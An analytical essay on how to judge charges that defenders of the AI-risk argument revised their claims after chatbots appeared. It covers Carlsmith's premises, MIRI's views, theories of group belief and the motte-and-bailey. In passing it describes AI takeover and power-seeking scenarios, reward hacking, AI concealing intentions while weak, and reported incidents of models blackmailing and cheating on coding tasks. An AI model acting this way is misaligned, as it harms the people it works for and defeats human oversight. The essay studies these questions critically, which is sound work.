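# Judging revisions of the AI risk argument when no single text states it

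## The case for AI risk, where it was written, and what happened after 2022

The AI risk argument is a family of arguments that AI systems more capable than humans could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer and researcher, did more than anyone to start it. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He at first wanted the institute to build a superintelligent AI, and shifted its focus to the dangers when he came to see them, according to *More Was Possible*, Collier's 2025 review of Yudkowsky's latest book. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the fullest version of the argument in 2014. The bluntest recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Many others have written their own versions, often because they disagreed with Yudkowsky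 or Bostrom about some step, and there is no version that all the defenders accept.

After chatbots spread in late 2022, critics began to say that defenders of the AI risk argument had changed it. Defenders often answer that they never made the claim in question, or that they have always made their current one. To judge such a dispute, a reader has to know roughly what the argument is and where people wrote it down, and needs a way to tell a changed claim from a reworded one.

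### The argument in six premises

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects the argument, and for his target he picked a version by Joseph Carlsmith, who wrote it while at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out six premises about the years up to 2070. In plainer words than his:

1. People will be able to build, at a bearable price, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power (science, engineering, strategy, persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what power would do for those plans.
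2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems of this kind that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look good enough to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems will in fact seek power in this way and do enormous damage. Carlsmith suggests a trillion dollars' worth as the mark.
5. The power-seeking will grow until it has permanently disempowered more or less all of humanity.
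6. That would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true, so the probability of the whole argument is the product of six numbers, and a reader who finds every premise fairly likely can still end up with a low result. Carlsmith arrived at about 5%. In *The Problem*, published on MIRI's website in February 2025, the institute's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at upward of 90% unless there is an aggressive policy response soon. The two figures measure slightly different events, but that difference can hardly explain such a wide gap.

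The premises about power-seeking rest on two theses that Bostrom named in a 2012 paper. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini survey both theses and the objections to them in *Artificial Intelligence*. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, certain subgoals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown, help with a wide variety of final goals. For example, an AI that only wants to prove theorems could still use money to hire research assistants. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any final goal can be combined with any level of intelligence, so a very intelligent system need not want anything humans would approve of.

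Bales and colleagues describe two ways a system might acquire a bad goal. First, its designers may reward the wrong thing. A program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect them instead of racing. Second, a system may learn a habit that works well in training and badly elsewhere. One program learned to pick up shields in a game with monsters, and kept collecting them where there were no monsters.

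Critics have challenged nearly all of this. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) lists objections to every premise except the one about incentives. Thorstad himself objects to the inference that an AI will take power because power would help it achieve its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, he writes, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Defenders of the argument would have to show that AI systems will care so little about anything else that they will accept humanity's disempowerment in pursuit of their goals. In 2019, Eric Drexler challenged an earlier step in the argument, saying that engineers can and should build advanced AI without goals of the relevant kind.

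People who worry about AI risk disagree most about fast takeoff, a rapid, sharp rise of AI from below human ability to far above it. Carlsmith has no premise about it and doesn't regard it as essential. MIRI's older version of the argument relies on it heavily. In that version, AI becomes better than humans at AI research and improves itself in a loop (an intelligence explosion, or FOOM) until a single agent outdoes all of humanity together, and its values are warped beyond recognition along the way. Collier, who counts herself among the worried, calls fast takeoff probably the most controversial premise in that community. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, concluded that Bostrom's book had also relied on a sudden jump, and that the researchers Paul Christiano and Katja Grace had since dropped that premise but were still worried. Collier finds that worried people broadly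 agree that a superintelligent AI would be able and inclined to take over, but agree less that everyone would die.

### Where people wrote it down

These are the main venues, in rough order of date. The dates for the mailing list and the blogs come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*.

- SL4, a mailing list on transhumanism and superintelligent AI, from 6 February 2000. Yudkowsky created it and argued there often.
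- Overcoming Bias, a group blog, from November 2006. Its principal contributors were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In November and December 2008 the two of them debated fast takeoff in a series of posts that MIRI later turned into an ebook.
- LessWrong, a community blog that Yudkowsky started in February 2009 with his Overcoming Bias posts as seed material. Readers know these daily posts as the Sequences, and *A Brief History of LessWrong* mentions a later edited volume of them, *Rationality: A-Z*.
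- Papers and talks, from about 2008. Yudkowsky wrote a chapter on AI for a 2008 book on global catastrophic risks, and Steve Omohundro published "The Basic AI Drives" the same year. Bostrom's paper on the two theses followed in 2012, as did "The Singularity and Machine Ethics" by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm of the Singularity Institute. The institute also ran a conference, the Singularity Summit, until it sold it in December 2012, and Yudkowsky gave a much-cited talk at Stanford in 2016.
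- Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, 2014.
- Arbital, a would-be successor to Wikipedia, where Yudkowsky, Soares, Christiano and others wrote explanatory pages between about 2015 and 2017. LessWrong's *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* offers a reading order for some of them, which neither Yudkowsky nor MIRI has endorsed.
- Posts and reports by people outside MIRI, many of them from 2019 to 2021. Christiano's "What failure looks like" (2019) is the best known of the posts; Carlsmith's report belongs here as well.
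- MIRI's two statements of 2025, *The Problem* in February and the book by Yudkowsky and Soares on 16 September. MIRI staff wrote the web statement independently of the book.

Later accounts get some of these dates slightly wrong. LessWrong's *History of Less Wrong* dates SL4 to around 2001. Collier says the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2014, but MIRI (2013) announced the new name on 30 January of that year. She also says the basic story was set out in writings mostly from 2005 to 2008, on LessWrong among other places, but LessWrong did not exist yet.

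The amount of writing varies greatly between venues. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* estimates that Yudkowsky's share of Arbital alone is about a quarter of a million words. On other parts of the argument, little has been written. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had examined the classic versions more closely than almost anyone when he spoke to Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*. He found that many of the newer arguments consisted of a couple of blog posts from the previous year. He thought some of them were plausible, but would not have wanted millions of dollars and many careers to depend on them.

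### What chatbots changed

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It and its successors follow ordinary instructions and answer most moral questions as a sensible person would. Readers who then returned to the older texts found many examples of a machine causing disaster by carrying out a short command too literally.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave one of these in 2019. People ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it has given tumours to every living human to run medical trials. Thorstad tried the case on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as it could, and it listed sensible strategies. Then he asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, which his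 instruction had not ruled out. It refused, on the grounds that its goal was to save lives and end suffering.

One exchange with one model is weak evidence about what more powerful systems will do. An answer in a chat window is also better evidence of what a system knows about human wishes than of what it will pursue. But the result is easy to repeat, and Thorstad invites readers to try a similar question on whichever model they prefer. Collier cites evidence on a larger scale. By September 2025, she notes, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and openly hostile behaviour had become extremely rare. Her example of such behaviour is the Bing chatbot's "Sydney" persona, which flew into a jealous rage after it failed to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier doesn't think the problem is solved, and she agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that methods that work on today's models may fail on more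 capable and autonomous ones.

The objection is older than the chatbots. In 2020 Garfinkel pointed out that engineers can train systems to do things nobody can specify precisely, such as recognising faces or flying helicopters, and asked why human preferences should be any different. After 2022 anyone could see what he meant by using a chatbot. So people began to argue about the earlier case for AI risk, including whether MIRI had ever said that machines would fail to grasp human values and whether the case had ever depended on a sudden jump in ability, since successive models had improved in fairly predictable steps.

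The argument was already changing before 2022. Ngo (2019), in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, identified at least six distinct arguments for the same conclusion after attending a conference that year. In the comments, he listed changes he thought he could see over the previous decade, warning that he was new to the field. He thought researchers talked less about AI improving itself and more about what happens when hardware scales up, and that more of them expected a slow takeoff. He also listed significant criticism of the "coherence arguments", which are meant to show that advanced AI will pursue its goals insatiably. A text from 2025 can therefore differ from one from 2008 for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

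### When a change is ad hoc

Critics tend to call changes to a theory ad hoc when they are made under pressure. Two philosophers of science gave the term a usable meaning. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934), Karl Popper let scientists rescue a theory with an extra assumption only if it made the whole theory easier to test. He considered a rescue ad hoc if it made the theory harder to test. Imre Lakatos, writing in 1970, judged a series of theories instead of a single one. He considered a change progress if the new version predicted a fact that the old one gave no reason to expect, and better still if someone then found that fact. He thought a change that predicted nothing new only protected the theory from being rejected.

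Uranus is the standard example. By the 1840s astronomers knew that the planet wasn't moving as Newton's theory required. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory and supposed that an unseen planet was pulling Uranus off course. He improvised this explanation in response to the failed prediction, but it implied a position for the new planet, and on 23 September 1846 Johann Galle in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of it. The change would have been ad hoc if Le Verrier had added that no telescope could ever show the planet and that it left no other trace, because it would have fitted Uranus just as well but given nobody anything to check. In 1859 he proposed another unseen planet to explain Mercury's orbit. That planet didn't exist, and Einstein's general relativity explained the orbit in 1915, but the proposal wasn't ad hoc, because astronomers could look for the planet.

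Claims about AI can pass or fail the same test. Suppose a writer sees chatbots handle moral questions well and says, for the first time in 2023, that dangerous systems will understand human values but not care about them. The claim is improvised because it came after the evidence. If the writer adds that models will behave worse when they believe nobody is watching, the change isn't ad hoc, because researchers can test that prediction, but if the writer adds only that the trouble will start at some level of ability that no existing system has, the change is ad hoc for now. If the same writer had said all this in 2015, the claim would count as anticipated and couldn't be an attempt to save the argument from the chatbot evidence, though it might have been untestable from the start.

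### Four verdicts

Ngo had three explanations for the shifts he saw. Newcomers might have brought their own arguments, or some of the original proponents might have changed their minds. It was also possible that only the emphasis was changing, because people had misread the proponents or the proponents had overstressed some of their beliefs. He doubted that any one of these explained everything. If a newcomer made the new claim, the older author hasn't revised anything. If the same author or institution made both the earlier and the later claim, there are four possible verdicts. These concern what the author claimed and admitted. They leave open whether a change was ad hoc, because an author can openly announce a revision that predicts nothing.

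A *restatement* is a later claim that the author's earlier texts already contained or clearly implied. Only the wording is new.

In a *change of emphasis*, the author has held both claims all along but now stresses one that used to get less attention. A commenter on Ngo's post who had been involved in the early days defended the first AI risk writers this way. The commenter wrote that many of the supposedly new arguments had come up in the early discussions, but perhaps nobody had written them up clearly or stressed them as much. But suppose the old conclusion depended on a load-bearing premise, one without which it no longer followed or followed with much less force. If the author now reaches the same conclusion without that premise, the argument has changed and not just its emphasis, even if every sentence of the new version appears somewhere in the old texts.

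An *open revision* is a changed claim whose author says it has changed. Carlsmith made one in May 2022, when he added a note to his abstract that his estimate had gone up from about 5% to more than 10%. Ngo made another when he later wrote on his post that his views had shifted significantly and that he now saw several of his separate arguments as facets of a single one.

A *silent revision* is a changed claim that its author presents as if it had been there all along. If Carlsmith had replaced his 5% estimate with 10%, left no note, and told a critic that 10% had always been his figure, that would have been a silent revision. Showing that the claim changed is not enough to call a revision silent. There must also be evidence that the author passed the new claim off as old, such as a denial or a phrase like "we have always said". If an author states a new claim without mentioning the old one,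 a reader can't yet tell which kind of revision it is.

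## Deciding whose claim was revised

Critics who complain about moved goalposts often say that "the doomers" used to claim AI wouldn't understand what people want, and now that it does, they claim it won't care. Nobody can check that, because "the doomers" could mean Yudkowsky, everyone who works at MIRI, or anyone who has ever worried about AI on a forum. In a group that loose, a critic can always find one person who made the old claim and another who makes the new one.

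For a reader to be able to check a charge of revision, it has to include the person or group that made the claim, their old claim, the evidence against it, and their new claim. Both claims need to be quoted, and the claims and the evidence need dates. "Carlsmith put the risk at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% in May 2022" has everything except the evidence. It shows a revision, but a reader can't tell from it whether Carlsmith was responding to anything.

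Many mistaken charges of revision misidentify who held the claim. If one writer made the old claim and a different writer makes the new one, the critic has found a disagreement between two people, not a revision. A claim can be held by a single person, an institution such as MIRI, a school of writers who share an argument, or a whole community, and a critic needs different evidence for each.

### One person

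A signed text is enough to attribute its claims to its author, but it may not show how much the author's case depends on any of them, as Rohin Shah found in November 2021. Shah, an AI safety researcher, was summarizing a long debate between Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo for the Alignment Newsletter. The debate had begun that September on Discord. On 6 November he emailed his draft to both men and asked them to check that he wasn't misrepresenting them. MIRI published the emails in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022).

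The draft gave Yudkowsky's "main argument" in four steps. People will keep improving AI until either it destroys the world or someone uses it for a drastic act that stops careless people from destroying the world. In both cases the AI must produce plans that change the world, which requires it to forecast, weigh consequences and get around obstacles. Developers select systems for impressive results, which does nothing to control the plans' goals, and most goals give a system reasons to survive and seek power. None of the proposed remedies seems to prevent this.

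Yudkowsky asked people to stop calling things his main argument unless he had called them that himself. He described what he had said as "answers that I customized for Richard Ngo's questions" and wrote that he would have stressed other things if Ngo had asked different questions. He was happy with the description "His argument in the dialogue with Richard Ngo".

Shah accepted this but still wanted to tell his readers what the argument was for, so he offered some possibilities. It might be one of several fairly independent arguments for doom, in which case refuting it would hardly change Yudkowsky's overall view. It might be his main argument, with some odd emphases for Ngo's benefit, in which case refuting it would make a big difference. Or it might be something he rarely thought about that had somehow become the topic. Shah also allowed for something in between, or something else. He asked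 what the main argument was, if there was one. The published emails contain no answer.

In a note that now opens the Ngo and Yudkowsky debate transcript, Yudkowsky wrote that people get stuck on different points, so his side of a conversation changes drastically depending on whom he is talking to. He said he used to have to argue for the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence, and the possibility of superintelligence, but by 2021 most people close to Open Philanthropy got stuck on other things. He asked readers to write "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", because they could observe that he had replied but were only guessing, often wrongly, at how he ranked his replies.

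I think Yudkowsky is right about this, and it matters to anyone who compares his old texts with his new ones.

A critic who compares a text for people who doubted that superintelligence was possible with one for people who took it for granted will find a large shift in emphasis, even if Yudkowsky hasn't changed his mind about anything. His rule is also easy for a critic to follow, because a charge of revision only requires stating what Yudkowsky wrote and when.

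The rest of the exchange shows the risk of relying on summaries. Shah was careful and well informed, and both debaters still corrected him, so a critic who relies on a summary that nobody checked can expect worse errors. Yudkowsky rejected the words "unless we find a way to constrain the goals", partly because he didn't think in those terms. He offered a version he could accept, which was that we should expect an existential catastrophe "by default". Ngo disowned a sentence about why narrow AI couldn't destroy the world. Shah had also written that Yudkowsky found one of Ngo's ideas plausible but unlikely, and Yudkowsky answered that it was "just not plausible". Shah had taken the word "plausible" from a document about the debate, which ranked the idea "among the more plausible advance-specified miracles".

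But Shah's question was fair too. A revision matters to the argument only if the argument depended on the changed claim, and the author is the obvious person to ask whether it did. If every argument is an answer to somebody's question and none is the main one, critics can refute them one at a time for years without learning whether they have weakened the overall case. Yudkowsky could have answered without naming a main argument, by telling Shah that he had several independent ones. Critics would then have known that they had to refute them all.

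When an author doesn't answer, a critic can still check whether the conclusion follows from the text without the premise in question. This shows only what the written argument needs, since the author may privately rely on something else. But an author who wouldn't say what his case rested on is in a weak position to claim that a part of it never mattered after someone has refuted that part.

### An institution

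An institution can make a claim that few of its staff would make on their own. In *Modelling collective belief*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1987) proposed that a group's belief is something its members accept jointly. She rejected what she calls the summative account, on which a group believes something if all or most of its members do.

Gilbert and Pilchman give the later version in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. They say that the members of a group collectively believe a claim if and only if they are jointly committed to believe it as a body. People become jointly committed when they all openly show that they are ready to be, and normally none can then cancel the commitment alone. In one of their examples, Joe remarks to Karen that it's a lovely day, and she agrees. They meet Fred, who grumbles about the weather, and Karen tells him, "We think it's a lovely day!"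 She is right about what she and Joe believe together, even if neither personally likes the weather. Joe can still tell Fred that he personally has doubts, but if he simply agrees with Fred while speaking as one of the pair, Karen has the standing to rebuke him.

Members can also commit themselves in advance to whatever their leader says in certain settings. A critic may therefore hold an institution to a text that most of its staff had no part in writing, such as MIRI's web statement *The Problem*. A researcher's comment on a forum doesn't commit MIRI in this way unless the researcher was speaking for the institute.

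Posts by several employees show what those employees thought, and a critic can attribute those views to each of them. Matthew Barnett, for example, treated three MIRI authors as a group when he questioned what they had said about human values. This grouping is fair if each author made both the old claim and the new one, or signed a text that did. If only one of them did, the critic can say only that this author revised the claim.

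Jennifer Lackey objects that Gilbert's account can't distinguish a group's beliefs from its lies and bullshit, and *Group belief reconceived* amends the account to meet her objection. Other philosophers say that Gilbert describes acceptance rather than belief, meaning a policy of using a claim as a premise whether or not anyone feels it to be true. A reader judging a revision can mostly ignore this dispute, because an institution that publicly commits itself to one claim and later to an incompatible one has revised its position, whatever its staff believed. The dispute becomes important if a critic also accuses the institution of lying.

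Institutions are also responsible for their past positions. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, imagine a political party that decides in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When it considers in September whether to cut other spending, it must either choose consistently with both earlier decisions or revise one of them. An institute remains responsible for its past claims even after its staff changes, so a critic can fairly ask a new director, who may never have believed the old claim, whether the institute has withdrawn it.

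### A school or a community

A school of thought has no leader who can commit the other members to a position. The writers who expected an intelligence explosion, for example, cited one another and shared an argument, but none of them could speak for the rest. A critic can still say that such a school has changed its view, meaning that most members held one view at an earlier date and most hold another now. To support that claim, the critic needs to count the members who held each view at each date, using a list of members drawn up before looking at what they said. Otherwise the critic may be tempted to count as members whoever fits the charge. The critic also has to check that the members are the same people at both dates, because a school's majority view can change as people join and leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

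Attributing a claim to a whole community is harder still. Andersen (2017), in *Community Beliefs and Scientific Change*, argues that whole scientific communities rarely have collective beliefs in Gilbert's sense. Two people or a research team can form such a belief in a short conversation, but the members of a large community would need a reason to commit jointly to something most of them already believe, and Andersen can't find a convincing one. K. Brad Wray reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that members of a research team depend on each other's work towards a goal, while members of a scientific specialty are held together only by thinking alike.

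Andersen makes an exception for consensus conferences. In 1994 the US National Institutes of Health held one on ulcers. A panel of 14 people with varied expertise and no strong stake in the subject heard from 22 researchers, took comments from the audience, and then issued a statement it called a "snapshot in time". Andersen finds it plausible that the researchers in that field accepted the statement as their common view, most of them tacitly.

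People who worry about AI risk have never agreed on a single statement of their argument. The nearest thing is probably the one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, which hundreds of researchers and executives signed. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It gave no reasons, so a critic can hold the signatories to the conclusion but not to any particular argument for it.

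Gilbert's point about rebukes gives a rough test of whether a group holds a claim collectively. Someone who denies fast takeoff on LessWrong will get plenty of counterarguments, but nobody there is entitled to rebuke them for breaking a commitment. So "the community used to claim this" can only mean that most of its members did, and a critic who says it needs a survey or a count to support it.

### Why a field's arguments shift

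Ngo ran into this difficulty with his 2019 post on the arguments for AI safety. The post originally warned of motivated thinking "if your conclusions remain the same but your reasons" for holding them change. Wei Dai, who had himself been making arguments about AI risk since the early days, commented that the warning was unfair if Ngo meant it for people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

Wei Dai gave examples of early work that had already raised supposedly newer concerns. Yudkowsky's old proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, took into account the danger that humans can't safely be given absolute power. Early writers had also favoured a single dominant AI partly because they feared where competition between many AIs would lead. Ngo apologised and said he had meant to evaluate the field as a whole.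 The sentence now refers to "the conclusions of a field". This wording is kinder to the early writers but harder to check, because readers can no longer tell from it whose reasons changed.

Ngo then offered his three explanations: new people, changed minds, and misreading or a change of emphasis. He thought the first two would each be weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. Wei Dai replied that even an important field would show some of both, so only an unusual amount should count. Ngo answered that he had found more shifts than he had expected, which might lower his opinion of the original arguments from "absolutely incredible" to "very very good". Wei Dai realised he had misunderstood, and agreed that someone who discovers more change than they had assumed should become less confident.

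Another commenter, Vaniver, suggested that the cause was successes in narrow AI, which had made it easier to believe that people could build a dangerous system directly from its components. If taking over the world needs five cognitive modules and not 500, nobody has to suppose that an AI must first improve itself. Vaniver called this mostly a shift in emphasis, but it sounds more like people changed their minds. If they once thought self-improvement was the only way to get from a system humans could build to one that could take over, and later didn't, they gave up a premise the argument had depended on.

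Texts with names and dates can usually separate the three explanations:

- If new people brought the new argument, it first appears under their names, and the older authors either keep making the old one or say nothing. Adamczewski's history, for instance, attributes the older argument to Bostrom and the newer ones to other researchers.
- A changed mind leaves two incompatible statements by one person, or an admission like the one Ngo later added to his post.
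- If critics misread an author, there should be a passage from before the dispute in which the author says what they say now, or rejects the critics' reading.
- If only the emphasis moved, the early passage exists but the author gave it little space.

An author's recollection years later is weaker evidence than any of these, because somebody who changed their mind without noticing will sincerely report that critics misread them. All three things can happen in one field at once, so an accurate account of a field is often a list of people, some of whom changed their minds and some of whom arrived later with views of their own.

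### How a group can seem to change when nobody has

Combining people's views can produce a revision that no one made. Legal scholars noticed the underlying problem in courts, and philosophers now call it the discursive dilemma. In an example List and Pettit use, three judges must find a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant breached it. One judge accepts only that the contract was valid, another accepts only the breach, and the third accepts both. A majority therefore accepts each premise, but a majority also rejects liability. Each judge is consistent, but a court that decided every question by majority vote would contradict itself.

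List and Pettit proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose a procedure gives all members equal weight, applies the same rule to every proposition, and reaches a verdict on each. If the propositions are logically connected as the judges' questions are, some combination of members' views, each consistent on its own, will make the group's verdicts inconsistent.

Three invented writers on AI all think that AI will take over if and only if it is able to and tries to.

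| | AI will be able to take over | AI will try to take over | AI will take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | yes | no | no |
| Brook | no | yes | no |
| Cole | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

All three hold the same views in 2025 as in 2015. Cole accepts both premises and expects a takeover, while the other two each accept only one premise and think a takeover won't happen. In 2015 a critic asks them about the two premises, finds a majority for each, and concludes that this school expects a takeover. In 2025 the critic asks about the takeover itself, finds that two of the three say it won't happen, and reports that the school has quietly dropped its conclusion.

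List's *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* also describes the reverse pattern. All the members of a legislature want to protect a natural habitat, but a majority votes down every proposed reason for protecting it. Three other writers on AI could be in the same position, all expecting a catastrophe but each believing in a different route to it.

| | One AI suddenly improves itself and takes over | Competition makes people hand over control bit by bit | Many deployed systems take over together | There will be a catastrophe |
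|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dunn | yes | no | no | yes |
| Ellis | no | yes | no | yes |
| Frost | no | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | no | no | no | yes |

Suppose a critic shows in 2023 that AI improves too smoothly for Dunn's story to be right. Ellis replies that the case for AI risk never needed a sudden jump. This is true of Ellis's own case, as old posts by Ellis confirm. But to a critic who thinks of all three as "the doomers", they seem to have switched positions as soon as the first was criticized. If the critic then refutes Ellis, Frost's reply will look like a second retreat.

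The critic can find out by checking what Dunn now believes. If Dunn now expects a catastrophe by Ellis's route, Dunn has revised the argument, and the critic can accuse Dunn of that by name. If Dunn still defends the sudden jump, Dunn may be wrong but hasn't revised anything.

This pattern can arise easily. Suppose that each member of a large group has a 30% chance of accepting each of three reasons, independently of the others. About 66% will accept at least one reason, and with it the conclusion, while about 70% will reject any given reason. List shows that with three reasons, any chance of acceptance between roughly 21% and 50% makes this pattern almost certain once the group is large enough. Writers on AI influence each other, so their opinions aren't independent and the exact figures don't apply to them.

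A critic may still find it suspicious that people agree on a conclusion but reject each other's reasons for it. Ngo took the growing number of arguments as weak evidence against their quality. He also relayed a comparison to nuclear weapons from Beth Barnes, another researcher. Before the weapons were built, people might have feared deliberate use, an accident, an unexpectedly large chain reaction, or political instability. Campaigners in the 1930s could have disagreed about all of these and still been right to worry.

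### Bold claims and modest claims by different people

When Ellis answers for Dunn, critics may call the reply a motte-and-bailey. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel took the name from a type of medieval castle with pleasant land that is hard to defend (the bailey) and a grim tower to retreat to (the motte). Slate Star Codex's *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* (2014) describes someone who makes a bold claim, retreats to an obvious one when challenged, insists that they never meant anything more, and returns to the bold claim once the challenger has left. In one of its examples, some people are certain that a singularity will come, because they say the word only means a time when technology is too strange to imagine. The rest of the time, they use the word to mean an intelligence explosion, which is much less certain.

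The post also describes the reverse tactic, the weak man, in which a critic attacks a real but unrepresentative opponent because that opponent is easier to beat. In the same exchange, the critic can accuse Ellis of hiding in the motte while Ellis accuses the critic of picking on Dunn. Both accusations can be mistaken, since Ellis never made the bold claim and Dunn's view may be as common as anyone else's.

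Shackel has considered whether a motte-and-bailey charge can work when different people make the two claims. He points out that a fallacy is a fault in an argument, and that remarks by different people don't add up to one argument. But he regards a motte-and-bailey as a doctrine, a body of claims, and anyone who declares adherence to a doctrine can be criticized for all of it. Some believers can then advance the bold part while relying on others to defend the modest part.

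So the critic has to show that Ellis holds the same doctrine as Dunn. Saying "I worry about AI risk" doesn't show this, since Ellis might worry for different reasons. Signing a text that contains Dunn's claim, or recommending Dunn's book as a statement of Ellis's own view, would show it. The critic can also look at how Ellis uses the modest claim. If Ellis demands policies that make sense only if AI will take over without warning, Ellis's argument depends on a sudden jump, whatever Ellis says when challenged.

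It is harder to tell whose claim was revised in the AI risk debate than in a church whose members recite a creed. The blog post recommends dropping the labels and debating specific claims, and adds that if it is even slightly difficult to tell who is using a motte-and-bailey, the discussion went wrong long before. That is good advice for someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous, but anyone judging whether Dunn has been honest with readers still has to look at what Dunn wrote, because nothing Ellis says can settle that question.

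## Choosing a text to stand for the argument

A critic who wants to answer the AI risk argument as a whole, rather than one person's claim, has to decide which text to answer. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that they had "no standard argument to respond to". They founded Mechanize, a company that hopes eventually to automate all valuable work, and their critics tell them they are helping to destroy the world. They chose to answer Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because, they wrote, Yudkowsky is the central figure among people who worry about AI and the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case.

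Barnett and colleagues found Yudkowsky and Soares's book hard to answer. They took its thesis to be that AI systems trained roughly as today's are will end up with preferences very different from ours and, once powerful enough, will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't set out their premises, and nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself a story. The chapter with the main argument spends about 800 words on a dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 on an invented company and its AI, "Mink". Barnett and colleagues found practically no research on real models in it. The closest they found was in the book's online supplement, which lists six kinds of bad behaviour by real systems, including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, and an episode in which the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this behaviour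 to alien drives. Barnett and colleagues answer that all of it is distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person.

### The charge of explaining things afterwards

In the essay, Barnett and colleagues also accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of revising their argument. The two were writing about how to make AI safe long before language models existed. According to Barnett and colleagues, they did not foresee those models or predict that systems this capable would be easy to make friendly, and whenever new evidence seems to count against their theory, they reply that the theory was always compatible with it. Barnett and colleagues think that either the two are reinterpreting their old claims or those claims were always too vague to rule anything out, and that in both cases the theory only explains data after the fact.

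Someone judging a revision needs to know whether Yudkowsky and Soares reinterpreted their old claims and passed the new reading off as the original, which would be a silent revision, or whether the claims were always vague. In the second case they revised nothing, and critics could have made the same complaint in 2010. Readers can't tell from the essay, because all its quotations from Yudkowsky and Soares come from the 2025 book and its supplement. A failure to predict friendly chatbots can't substitute for evidence of an old claim, because someone who never said how chatbots would behave has nothing to retract.

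There is also some tension between calling the theory unfalsifiable and saying that the evidence goes against it. Barnett and colleagues write that the theory would most naturally predict that people catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that this rarely if ever happens. If so, the theory made a prediction that failed. They could reply that its defenders avoid this conclusion by saying a weak AI would hide its intentions. That would be a good reply if defenders had thought of this only after chatbots turned out to be friendly, but the idea was in print by 2014.

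Other critics make the opposite complaint. *Against doom and pause AI*, a list of recommended reading for sceptics, includes the remark that "team doom" has seemingly not changed any of its opinions while the landscape has changed. Both complaints could be accurate if the conclusion has stayed the same and the reasons have changed, but a reader would need a dated record of the old reasons to know that.

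### What the replies were about

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to work out how to do the most good, and drew comments there from January 2026. Many of the comments were about whether money had biased one side or the other, but two commenters argued about which text a critic should answer.

Tristan Katz agreed that no single text unites people worried about AI, but thought this gave critics more work. They could read several texts and respond to the best version of the argument, as academics normally do. He found the book's presentation fairly weak and thought its emphasis on alien preferences was a distraction, because a superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. He and some friends had discussed the book, found flaws in it, and fixed them with ideas from elsewhere.

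Yarrow Bouchard replied that a critic could fairly judge the book on its own, because Yudkowsky and Soares had written it with great care and it was supposed to be their most up-to-date statement. Scholars compare many versions of an argument when they study Aristotle, but few people owe that effort to a living author with a new book out. Bouchard also doubted that Katz had repaired the argument. Without the claim about alien preferences, Katz had a different argument, which Yudkowsky and Soares would probably reject. Bouchard conceded that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares doesn't refute everyone who worries about AI.

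I think both were right, because they were asking different questions. Someone who wants to know whether AI is dangerous should look for the best version of the argument, whoever wrote it and even if nobody has written it yet. Someone who wants to know whether Yudkowsky and Soares are right about it should read their book. Neither approach shows whether they have changed their argument. To find that out, a reader has to compare the book with something they wrote earlier. A repaired version of the argument doesn't help, because its parts may come from different people and different years.

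The danger of assembling the argument from different sources is that one can always replace whichever part is being challenged. Katz, for example, offered as a better version an argument he had met in Bostrom's book and Rob Miles's videos, that an AI pursuing anything short of humanity's collective preferences would be disastrous, and that nobody can define those preferences. This drops the claim that Barnett and colleagues attacked in 2025, but it brings back an older one that many people had begun to doubt after using chatbots.

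In April, David Manheim objected that Barnett and colleagues accept only empirical evidence, and wrote that Yudkowsky had anticipated this in the Sequences. Manheim supported this claim about an old text with a link to a wiki page and cited no dated passage. Another commenter, nonn, defended the lack of experiments by arguing that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable.

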